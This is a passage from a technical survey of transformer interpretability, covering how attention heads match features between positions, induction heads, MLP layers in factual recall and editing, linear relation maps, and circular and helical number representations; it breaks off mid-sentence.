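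One study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. It found that some attention heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context, and did so more strongly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Suppressing the "correct answer" feature at the right option and adding it at a wrong one changed the model's choice.

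The clearest case for explaining attention by pairs comes from asking Haiku about the colour of a banana. It answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and other heads did so when they did not match. The pair of "banana" and "yellow" features raised the attention score in the first group and lowered it in the second, while "banana" and "red" had the opposite effect. The researchers had expected the model to work out the right colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

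In the question about yellow, the researchers then added a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one, only in these heads' queries. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped check sums. For "18+5=23", they matched a feature for numbers spaced five apart with a feature for "5".

Much of the linear account holds in this example. The heads read directions and write others, such as "plausible property" or "discordant statement", that a later probe could detect. But a list of the directions active at "banana" and "yellow" would not show that the model treats the two as a match. That information is in W_QK, as a number that connects the two directions, so it is knowledge in the sense of a disposition of the weights.

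A single pair of features rarely explains all of the attention between two positions. In a variant of the earlier prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" at the query matched "the token after Mary" at the key, and that features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions independently matched each other. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues developed a way to measure how many dimensions such a match takes up. For each query, they constructed one key that shared a chosen property with it and one that did not, keeping other properties the same. They multiplied every query coordinate by every key coordinate and averaged the results separately for the matching and non-matching keys. The difference between the two averages is a matrix whose rank gives the number of dimensions.

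In a single head trained on artificial data with two hidden properties, swapping the relevant parts of two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size moved much less of it. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition, and the method no longer recovered the right numbers of dimensions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues also applied the method to heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B that pick out the listed items in a requested category, and found interpretable subspaces for the categories.

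All of these methods explain scores better than they explain attention weights. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every competing position, but they have to search by hand for the ones that mattered. Luger and colleagues examined only one pair of positions at a time. They note that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" simply by giving A a higher score, and that their analysis would not reveal this.

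### Induction heads

Induction heads are the simplest well-understood case of matching between positions. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them as heads that complete sequences of the form A B … A with B. If "Aunt Sally" occurred earlier in a text, an induction head helps to predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". In its basic form, this takes three steps:

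1. A head in an earlier layer attends from "Sally" to the token before it and writes "the previous token was Aunt" into the stream at "Sally".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query contains "the current token is Aunt". Its QK circuit gives a high score to keys that contain "the previous token was Aunt", so the head attends to "Sally".
3. Its OV circuit copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt" and raises the logit of "Sally".

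In a one-layer model, the activation at "Sally" would contain no information about the preceding word when the head reads it. This is why Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Their one-layer models learned cruder rules, which raise the probability that token C follows token B if token A appeared anywhere earlier in the text.

A linear probe could find both "the current token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". But the algorithm works by matching these two features, and neither one specifies that step.

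Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer on random sequences in which a special token appeared twice. The model had to predict the token that followed the special token's first appearance. They split the weight matrices into simple pieces and looked for the ones that the output depended on. To choose where to attend, each layer's QK circuit needed only one query piece and one key piece, which form a single pair of directions. The second layer's value matrix, which carries the copied content, needed 11 pieces, about five of them at a time, probably because that content has to identify one token out of 128.

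Position was essential to the first match. The key at each token aligned with the position of the next token. When Christensen and Smith removed the positional information from the query, attention to the special token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

Larger models use more general versions. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads in the first step mainly matched a first name with a title before a name, though they did not analyse the effect of position. The heads in the second step combined a preference for any name with a preference for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only where these heads' QK circuits read it, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention weights in all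 the other heads, probably because other heads otherwise compensate.

Luger and colleagues found induction heads that match meaning, structure or sound rather than identical tokens. One head attended from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". Its strongest QK term paired an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. These heads therefore differed from literal induction heads only in which pairs the QK circuit matched.

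### Attention spread over several heads

One head can do several unrelated things, although we have so far treated the head as the natural unit of attention. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Haiku that connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. A single operation can also involve several heads.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, a successor to the one Christensen and Smith applied, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, and trains them so that few are needed on any one input. A query subcomponent reads one direction from the residual stream and can contribute to the queries of every head in the layer. A key subcomponent does the same for keys. The attention score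 is again a sum over pairs, but each pair is now a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent instead of two features.

The strength of such a pair also depends on the distance between the tokens. The model uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The same two subcomponents can therefore raise the score between neighbouring tokens and lower it between distant ones.

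One head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this attention to a single pair of subcomponents. Both subcomponents matter on nearly every token, and the pair is strongest at short distances. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

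This is good evidence that the behaviour belongs to the pair and not to one head. The OV circuits of these heads seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, which might let the layer carry more information forward than one head could. But the measured differences from random matrices were small, and Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that matters on about 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. A model could use this information to close a bracket or continue a list, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers use it.

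Their most specific example involves copulas, linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". One query subcomponent is strongly active on most copulas. It usually matters for the output after "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is unlikely", but not after "she" or "they". This is because it has little effect on attention unless one of two key subcomponents is active earlier in the text. One of these responds to "it", and the other responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The resulting detector for "it" followed by a copula is rather crude, because a copula can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

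The direction that the query subcomponent reads is present at the verb in both "it is" and "she is", so a probe at the verb could detect it in both. Whether the model uses this direction once it has formed depends on an earlier word, so an intervention at the verb could have a clear effect in one set of sentences and almost none in another.

The evidence for the copula detector is less direct than the evidence for attention to the previous token. It consists of the strength of the pairs, examples, and the method's own estimates of which subcomponents matter. For attention to the previous token, the researchers also removed the subcomponent and measured the attention. Both findings come from a very small model. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that nobody had confirmed a case in a real large language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in each head but clear in several heads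 together. Attention to recent tokens probably doesn't qualify, since we can recognise it in each head separately.

Pairs of single directions may also be too small a unit. A head's score can use as many dimensions as the head has, and Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions do not break down into a few simple pairs. They give as a possible example a head that helps select answers in multiple-choice questions. On other texts, the head matches many different features for relevant content, and they could not find a precise rule covering them all.

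### Why angles between queries or keys can mislead

Luger and colleagues found features for relevant content that were nearly at right angles in the residual stream but had a high cosine similarity once this head had turned them into keys. This does not show that the head treats the features as similar, because two models that compute exactly the same function can have different angles between their keys.

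A query q and a key k affect the attention weights only through their dot product. For any invertible matrix Λ, we can therefore replace every query q with qΛ and every key k with k(Λ⁻¹)ᵀ without changing any score, just as feature vectors and probe vectors could change together without changing a reading. We can build this change into the query and key matrices. For example, if q is (1, 2) and two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), we can double the first coordinate of the query and halve the first coordinate of both keys.

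| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Key A | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Key B | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1) |
| Score for A | 3 | 3 |
| Score for B | −1 | −1 |
| Cosine similarity of A and B | 0 | −0.6 |

The model attends exactly as before, but the angle between the keys has grown from 90° to about 127°. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles and lengths among queries or among keys are not properties of the model's function. RoPE allows fewer such changes, but we can still scale each pair of coordinates that it rotates by a different factor, which can change the angles in a head with more than one such pair. None of these changes alter the residual stream, so they do not affect the directions that probes find there.

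Any such change also preserves the sign of the dot product between a query and a key. This matters for the head that attends between places that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues subtracted the average from the queries for countries and from the keys for cities, then compared them. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of foreign ones. The negative sign explains why the head avoids a country's own cities. The size of the cosine similarity would change, because it also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

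Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, a method that saves memory on long texts by using cosine similarity to decide which stored keys to discard. It may work well, but it could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues propose comparing two keys by how much the score would change if one replaced the other, averaging the squared change over the queries that actually occur. In the example above, which has a single query, the scores differ by 4 both before and after the rescaling.

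Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues agree that its angles are real facts about that model. But a more general conclusion would require showing that those angles stay stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do.

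## MLP layers and the recall of facts

Attention heads mostly move information that earlier activations contain. In the prompt "The capital of France is", no word supplies the answer, so the model has to get "Paris" from its weights. Researchers have looked for such facts mainly in the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

### Neurons as detectors that write vectors

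Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading an MLP layer as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each neuron compares the activation with a key, its column of W_in, and writes a value, its row of W_out, to the residual stream.

To find out what the keys detect, they sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, many patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, topics such as television shows were more common.

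To find the token each value promotes most, the researchers multiplied the value by the unembedding matrix and took the highest-scoring token. From layer 11 on, up to 3.5% of these tokens matched the next word of the passage that activated the corresponding neuron most strongly, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower layers, almost none did. Some neurons therefore detect a pattern and directly predict the next word, but they are uncommon. Most values probably matter through their effect on later layers or in combination with other values.

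A layer's output usually combines the contributions of many neurons. A typical passage activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. For at least 68% of passages, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. The 25 passages that activate a neuron most strongly also provide little evidence of what it contributes when it is only weakly active.

The activation function makes the layer nonlinear. It allows a neuron to contribute to the output for some inputs and not for others, which lets the layer respond to combinations of features. Without it, W_in and W_out would merge into a single matrix, as would any number of such layers in a row.

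### A worked example: exclusive or

Suppose that x₁ is 1 if a review puts "not" before an adjective, and x₂ is 1 if the adjective is a negative one. Otherwise they are 0. "Bad" and "not good" express a negative judgement, while "good" and "not bad" express a positive one. The judgement is negative if exactly one of the features is 1, which makes it the exclusive or of the two. A single ReLU neuron is enough to compute it:

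y = x₁ + x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Text | x₁ | x₂ | Neuron | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not good" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No linear probe on x₁ and x₂ can recover y, for the same reason that no linear probe could recover disc colour in Othello-GPT.

After the layer, a linear probe recovers y perfectly, even if the layer doesn't write y along a direction of its own. If the layer only adds the neuron's output h to a stream that already contains x₁ and x₂, a probe can compute y as x₁ + x₂ − 2h.

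The two probing results show that the network computed y at this layer, but not how. Another network gives the same output for all four texts:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This network has one neuron for "not good" and one for "bad", while the original network's neuron detects "not bad". A probe on y works equally well for both networks, so we have to intervene to tell them apart. If we set the original network's neuron to zero, only its output for "not bad" changes, from 0 to 2. No single neuron in the two-neuron network has that effect. Setting both features to 0.5 also distinguishes the networks, since the original gives 1 and the two-neuron network gives 0.

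### Computing with features in superposition

In the example, each feature had its own coordinate. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, its neurons have to compute with overlapping directions. Take three features A, B and C in a plane, with directions of length 1 that are 120° apart. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, and the three add up to zero. A neuron can then compute "A and B" as

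2 ReLU(−v_C · x − 0.5)

| Active features | −v_C · x | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A alone or B alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| C alone | −1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| C and one of the others | −0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Two similar neurons can compute "A and C" and "B and C". The layer therefore combines three features that share two dimensions, and the threshold removes the interference. The layer makes a mistake only when all three features are active, because their vectors then cancel, so the computation relies on sparsity just as storage does. The key of the neuron that detects A and B together points directly away from C. Someone who compared this key with the three feature vectors might well conclude that the neuron detects the absence of C.

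*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of computation to facts. In their account, the vector for a subject such as France contains the answers to all the questions the model can be asked about it, with one component for the capital, another for the language, and so on. The MLP only has to select the right component. Many other accounts treat the MLP as a lookup table, whose size has to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

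A simplified version of the selection needs one neuron for each entry a of a component. Let a be 0 or 1, and let r be 1 if the prompt asks for that component's relation and 0 otherwise. The neuron computes

ReLU(a + r − 1)

This equals a if r is 1, and 0 if r is 0. If the code for "Paris" is (1, 0, 1) and the prompt asks for the capital, the capital neurons output (1, 0, 1) and the language neurons output zeros. Each neuron works the same way as the one that detects "not bad".

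For N subjects and R relations, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an activation width of about R log N and a small MLP are enough to recall the facts. The facts still take up space, but in the embedding table, which has one row per subject. Each fact can be decoded linearly from the subject's vector, but choosing between the facts is nonlinear.

They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Models with 128 dimensions memorised all the facts for up to 16 relations. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, 16 relations required 512 dimensions. They also froze a trained MLP, invented new facts and constructed subject vectors that encoded them. The MLP answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it had learned to select answers and not just to store particular ones.

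Models with too few dimensions also failed as the theory predicts. In 78–84% of their errors, they gave a true fact about the right subject but for the wrong relation. By chance, only 0.37% of errors would be of this kind.

Chains of facts are harder to store this way. For a model to answer questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one step, the vector for x would need a component for every possible chain. With 16 relations, that means 256 components for chains of two and 4,096 for chains of three. Otherwise, the model needs an MLP large enough to look up each link, or it must write out the intermediate answer and use it as the next subject. So even in theory, directions in the activation of one subject cannot store everything the model can work out.

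### From "France" to "Paris"

Real language models have dozens of layers, and most names consist of several tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. For our prompt, their account has three steps:

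1. Early MLP layers add information about France to the stream at "France".
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "capital of", to the last position, "is".
3. In later layers, attention heads at "is" attend to "France" and write "Paris" to the stream.

To test the first step, they multiplied the activation at the subject's last token by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Across the layers of GPT-2, the share of these tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose to nearly 50%. Switching off ten early MLP layers at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

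To study the later steps, they blocked the last position from attending to certain words in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and the effect came in later layers. In 68% of the prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top token in a vector that at least one of GPT-2's attention layers wrote to the last position. For MLP layers the figure was 31%. The attention heads did more than copy the top token from the subject's activation, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average.

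These results show how a fact that exists only in the weights becomes decodable during a run. But some of the weights that contain it are outside the MLP layers. In 30% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, some head's OV circuit alone, applied to one of the subject's tokens, put the answer among its top ten tokens. The embeddings also contain some of the information, probably more for "France" than for a rare name split into several fragments.

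In our prompt, "capital of" comes before "France", so the early layers at "France" could look up only the capital. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the lookup depends largely on the subject's name and much less on the preceding context. It cites Geva, Bastings and colleagues, and a 2023 Google DeepMind project that tried to reverse-engineer recall at the level of single neurons. If that is right, the model retrieves much of the information it stores about France, whether or not the prompt requires it.

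The measure based on Wikipedia is rather crude, because a related word may not be an answer the model can use. Rohweder and colleagues computed it for seven models and found that it did not predict how well a linear map could recover specific facts. In OLMo 3 7B, the correlation was negative (−0.40).

Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps on five models with up to 14 billion parameters. The maps predicted the unembedding vector of the answer's first token from the subject's activation, and were tested on new subjects. They worked best on activations from about 50–80% of the way through the models. In a separate test on a human-curated dataset, limited to facts that each model knew, the correct token came first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. This supports the idea that the answers are available to later layers in a linear format,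 but the researchers did not intervene on these models, so the result does not show whether the models use that format.

The roles of MLP and attention layers in recalling facts also vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important for recall in GPT-style models but reports that factual associations in Qwen models are more concentrated in the attention layers. The three steps therefore describe two older models well, but newer models may carry them out with different components.

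### Finding a fact and changing it

If we knew which weights contained a fact, we might expect to be able to change the fact by editing them. Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where facts are stored. They disturbed the tokens of the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored single activations from the undisturbed run to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the subject's last token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues placed more emphasis on earlier MLP layers and on the attention heads.

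Hase and colleagues (2023), as Geva, Bastings and colleagues report, then showed that researchers could change a fact by editing weights in places other than where such methods had located it. A simple edit shows how this is possible. Suppose that n* is the vector of neuron activations in some MLP layer at "France", and that adding a vector δ to the stream would make the model answer "Rome". We can add the matrix (n*)ᵀδ / |n*|² to W_out. For any vector of neuron activations n, the layer's output then changes by

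(n · n* / |n*|²) δ

At "France", n equals n*, so the layer writes exactly δ in addition to its normal output. At a word whose neuron activations hardly overlap with n*, almost nothing changes. The edit works at any layer where "France" activates a distinctive set of neurons and later components still read the layer's output, even if that layer stored nothing about Paris. The weights that originally produced "Paris" remain in place. A successful edit therefore shows that we can override a fact from that layer, but it doesn't show that the layer contains the fact.

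If restoring an activation during causal tracing brings the answer back, that activation carries enough information to recover the answer, but the weights of many earlier layers may have contributed to it.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) suggests that editing may be harder when subjects and facts share a common geometry than when the model stores a separate association for each pair. In the one-layer models of Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, changing the MLP's selection rule would affect every subject, so the natural way to change one fact would be to edit its subject's embedding.

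### One affine map for a whole relation

Even if many components take part in recall, their combined effect may be simple. The best evidence for this comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They replaced everything between the subject's activation in a middle layer, s, and the activation that produces the answer, o, with an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant vector:

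o ≈ βWs + b

They calculated this map from the model's Jacobian instead of training it on labelled answers. For a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", the Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of o for a small change in each entry of s. W is the average of this matrix over eight examples of the relation, and b is the average of o − Ws. The factor β scales W up, because the calculated W underestimated how much the output changes between subjects.

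They tested the map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model produce the same first token. Causality is the share of attempts in which the map can be used to change the model's answer. To turn "trumpet" into "guitar", for example, they took the activation o′ from a prompt about a guitarist and changed the subject's activation by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

using an approximate inverse of W. The attempt succeeded if the model's top prediction became "guitar".

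The 47 relations tested in GPT-J covered facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. In 48% of them, the map agreed with the model for most subjects. Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations, so the maps are evidence that the model uses linear representations as well as forming them. However, the researchers chose the layer separately for each relation to get the best results.

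The map can also reveal knowledge that does not appear in the model's output. In one prompt, the researchers stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then had the model complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer on 2% of such prompts, while the map ranked the true answer first on 54% of them when applied to the last mention of the subject.

But the map starts from an activation that the early layers have already enriched. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the same method to the subject's embedding, faithfulness was much lower. So for some relations, the computation after the lookup is close to affine, but the result doesn't show that the lookup itself is.

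### Why the map fails for some relations

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method Hernandez and colleagues tried was more than 6% faithful for this relation. They noticed that the relations with the lowest faithfulness tended to have people or companies as answers, and suggested that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

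Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how closely linearity follows frequency in the training data. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in the training data of OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J. In the OLMo models, the average count for a relation correlated with causality at 0.82. Causality averaged above 90% once the count exceeded about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. They also had checkpoints from the training of the OLMo models, where this held early as well as late.

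Accuracy usually rose with linearity, but there were exceptions. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples in the prompt, although causality was only 44%. These stars and constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls such facts in a way that the affine map does not capture. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, so the link with frequency is a correlation, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways.

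Rohweder and colleagues tried to predict from the subject's activation why the map in OLMo 3 7B was 87.5% faithful for capital cities but only 7.5% for people's fathers. They computed the model's Jacobians on a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", with other countries in place of France. They used these Jacobians to turn the activation at "France" into a score for every token, then recorded how highly the answer "Paris" ranked. Although the method used no information about the relation, its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations, compared with 0.46 for the number of documents that mention both subject and object.

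In six other models, the correlation for the neutral prompt ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, with 0.55 in the largest, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. A linear map may therefore work when early layers have already made the answer prominent in the subject's activation. Frequent pairs would then have an advantage because the model learns to associate them strongly. This explanation fits the three-step account of recall, though Rohweder and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational.

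They also found problems in the dataset behind all these results. The usual scoring uses only the first token of an answer. When they asked OLMo 3 where people had studied, it answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always predicts "University" would look quite faithful. Names can also be ambiguous. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish" and "Israel", probably because a well-known rabbi has the same surname. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they included "machining", because CNC also stands for computer-controlled machine tools. Some of the poor scores for stars may therefore come from the model misidentifying the subject, not from a nonlinear format.

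### What an accurate map leaves out

A map can be highly faithful even if it omits a nonlinear step. In the review example, suppose we call a judgement negative whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5. This linear rule is wrong only for "not bad". If that phrase makes up 5% of the test set, the rule agrees with the network 95% of the time, even though it leaves out the network's only neuron. When faithfulness is high, the nonlinear step rarely changes the answer on the test data, but that data may contain few of the cases that need it.

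Each map also holds the relation fixed. In the theory of Ravfogel and colleagues, the neuron that selects a component computes ReLU(a + r − 1). If the relation is always the one in question, r is 1 and the output is a. We could therefore fit a perfect linear map for every relation, even though selecting between relations depends entirely on ReLU. The maps by Hernandez and colleagues have a different W and b for each relation, but they do not explain how the words "capital of" lead the model to one map and "largest city of" to another.

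Rohweder and colleagues tested which part of each map specifies the relation. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant b from one relation (capital or largest city) with the subject term βWs from the other. They did the same for athletes, using sport and playing position as the relations. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Relation | Subjects | Original map | Subject term from the other relation | Constant alone |
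|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant mostly determines which relation the map computes, and one subject term can serve two relations fairly well. This makes sense if each term raises the logits of certain tokens. For Australia, the constant for capitals would raise Canberra, Paris and Rome, while the subject term would raise Canberra and Sydney. Canberra is the only token that both terms raise, so it would score highest. The two terms are added, and the only nonlinear step is picking the token with the highest score.

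The model may recall the easier facts in roughly this way. But it answered both questions correctly for all 22 countries, while the original maps were correct for only 12 countries on each question. When a country has two prominent cities, adding up the evidence is often not enough to tell them apart, so the model must do something more.

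## Features on circles, helices and curves

Calendar arithmetic, like recalling facts about countries, requires the model to combine two inputs, here a day and a number of days. Lee and colleagues list the circle of weekdays among their counterexamples to the strong claim that all features are directions. Researchers have also found that models represent numbers on a helix and character counts on a twisting curve. Such curves can refute the claim that every feature has a single direction and still be compatible with the rest of the linear account.

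### A circle in a plane

To place the days on a circle, we can give Monday the angle 0° and add 360/7 ≈ 51.4° for each later day.

| Day | Angle a | cos a | sin a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

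Suppose that a day with angle a adds the following vector to the activation, where v₁ and v₂ are two fixed directions at right angles:

cos(a) v₁ + sin(a) v₂

This circle lies in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂, but no single direction contains it. Along v₁, Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading, as do Thursday and Friday. Along any other direction, the readings also rise for part of the week and fall for the rest. The formula is still an ordinary sum of feature vectors, with the cosine and sine of the day's angle as its features.

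Each day is also linearly accessible. A probe with weights (−0.90, 0.43) gives 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and negative numbers for the remaining days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Thursday.

A circle refutes only the one-dimensional version of the linear account. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) likewise consider the circles they found linear because a small subspace contains them, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

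We still need a reason to treat the plane as one feature rather than two. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example of independent parts. The two coordinates of a day are not independent, because if the cosine is −0.90, the sine can have only two possible values. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so they measured how close each candidate came to being reducible.

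### Days and months in language models

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An autoencoder tends to cover a curved feature with many similar directions, so they grouped the learned directions by cosine similarity and plotted the part of the activation that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century, all of which ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on their measures. They could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups, so it is unclear how common such features are.

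The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. To replace Monday with Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in the circle's plane and set everything outside that plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

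This is good evidence that the plane carries enough information for the later layers to identify the day. In Mistral, the researchers also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. But the intervention changes only the input to the calculation, so it doesn't show that the model calculates by rotating the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems about days, about as many as it would have by guessing.

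### Adding days as angles

If a model did calculate on the circle, it could add days by adding angles. For "Thursday plus five days", Thursday has the angle 154.3° and five days correspond to 5 × 51.4° ≈ 257.1°:

154.3° + 257.1° = 411.4°

Subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 51.4°, which is Tuesday.

However, the activation contains the coordinates of the angles, not the angles themselves. The coordinates of the sum are

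cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

In our example, the first line gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62, the cosine of Tuesday's angle. Each term multiplies a coordinate of the day by a coordinate of the number. No linear map of the four coordinates can compute these products, for the same reason that no linear probe could recover disc colour in Othello-GPT. The planes can store both inputs, but the model needs a nonlinear layer to multiply their coordinates.

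If every prompt asked for five days later, b would be constant, and a single matrix could rotate each day to the right answer:

(x, y) → (−0.22x + 0.97y, −0.97x − 0.22y)

As with the affine maps for factual relations, the nonlinear part is selecting the calculation that the prompt asks for.

### One circle, two algorithms

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. They found that the model represents the numbers on circles and proposed that it adds their angles, a method later called the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues (2023) then found that some similar networks use a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

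We can see how the same circle supports both. The Pizza starts by adding the two vectors. If circle(a) stands for the point (cos a, sin a), then

circle(a) + circle(b) = 2 cos((a − b)/2) · circle((a + b)/2)

The result points along the average of the two angles, or in the opposite direction. For Thursday and five days, it is (−1.12, −0.54), at an angle of 205.7°. A nonlinear layer then doubles the angle to 411.4°, which is equivalent to 51.4°. Doubling the opposite angle, 25.7°, would give the same answer.

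In the Clock, the result has the same length for every pair of inputs, but in the Pizza, the length of the intermediate vector is 2|cos((a − b)/2)|. This length is 1.25 for Thursday and five days but only 0.45 for Monday and three days, so we would expect a network that uses the Pizza to make less confident predictions for some pairs than for others. A plot of the input circle wouldn't show which algorithm a network uses.

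Removing the circle wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses either, since both need the circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network that solved every test problem. When they kept only the embedding directions for the relevant sines and cosines, accuracy was 94%. When they removed only those directions, accuracy was 3%. This establishes which features the network uses but not how it combines them.

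### Numbers on a helix

A circle alone does not suit ordinary addition, because numbers do not return to their starting point. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number a approximately as

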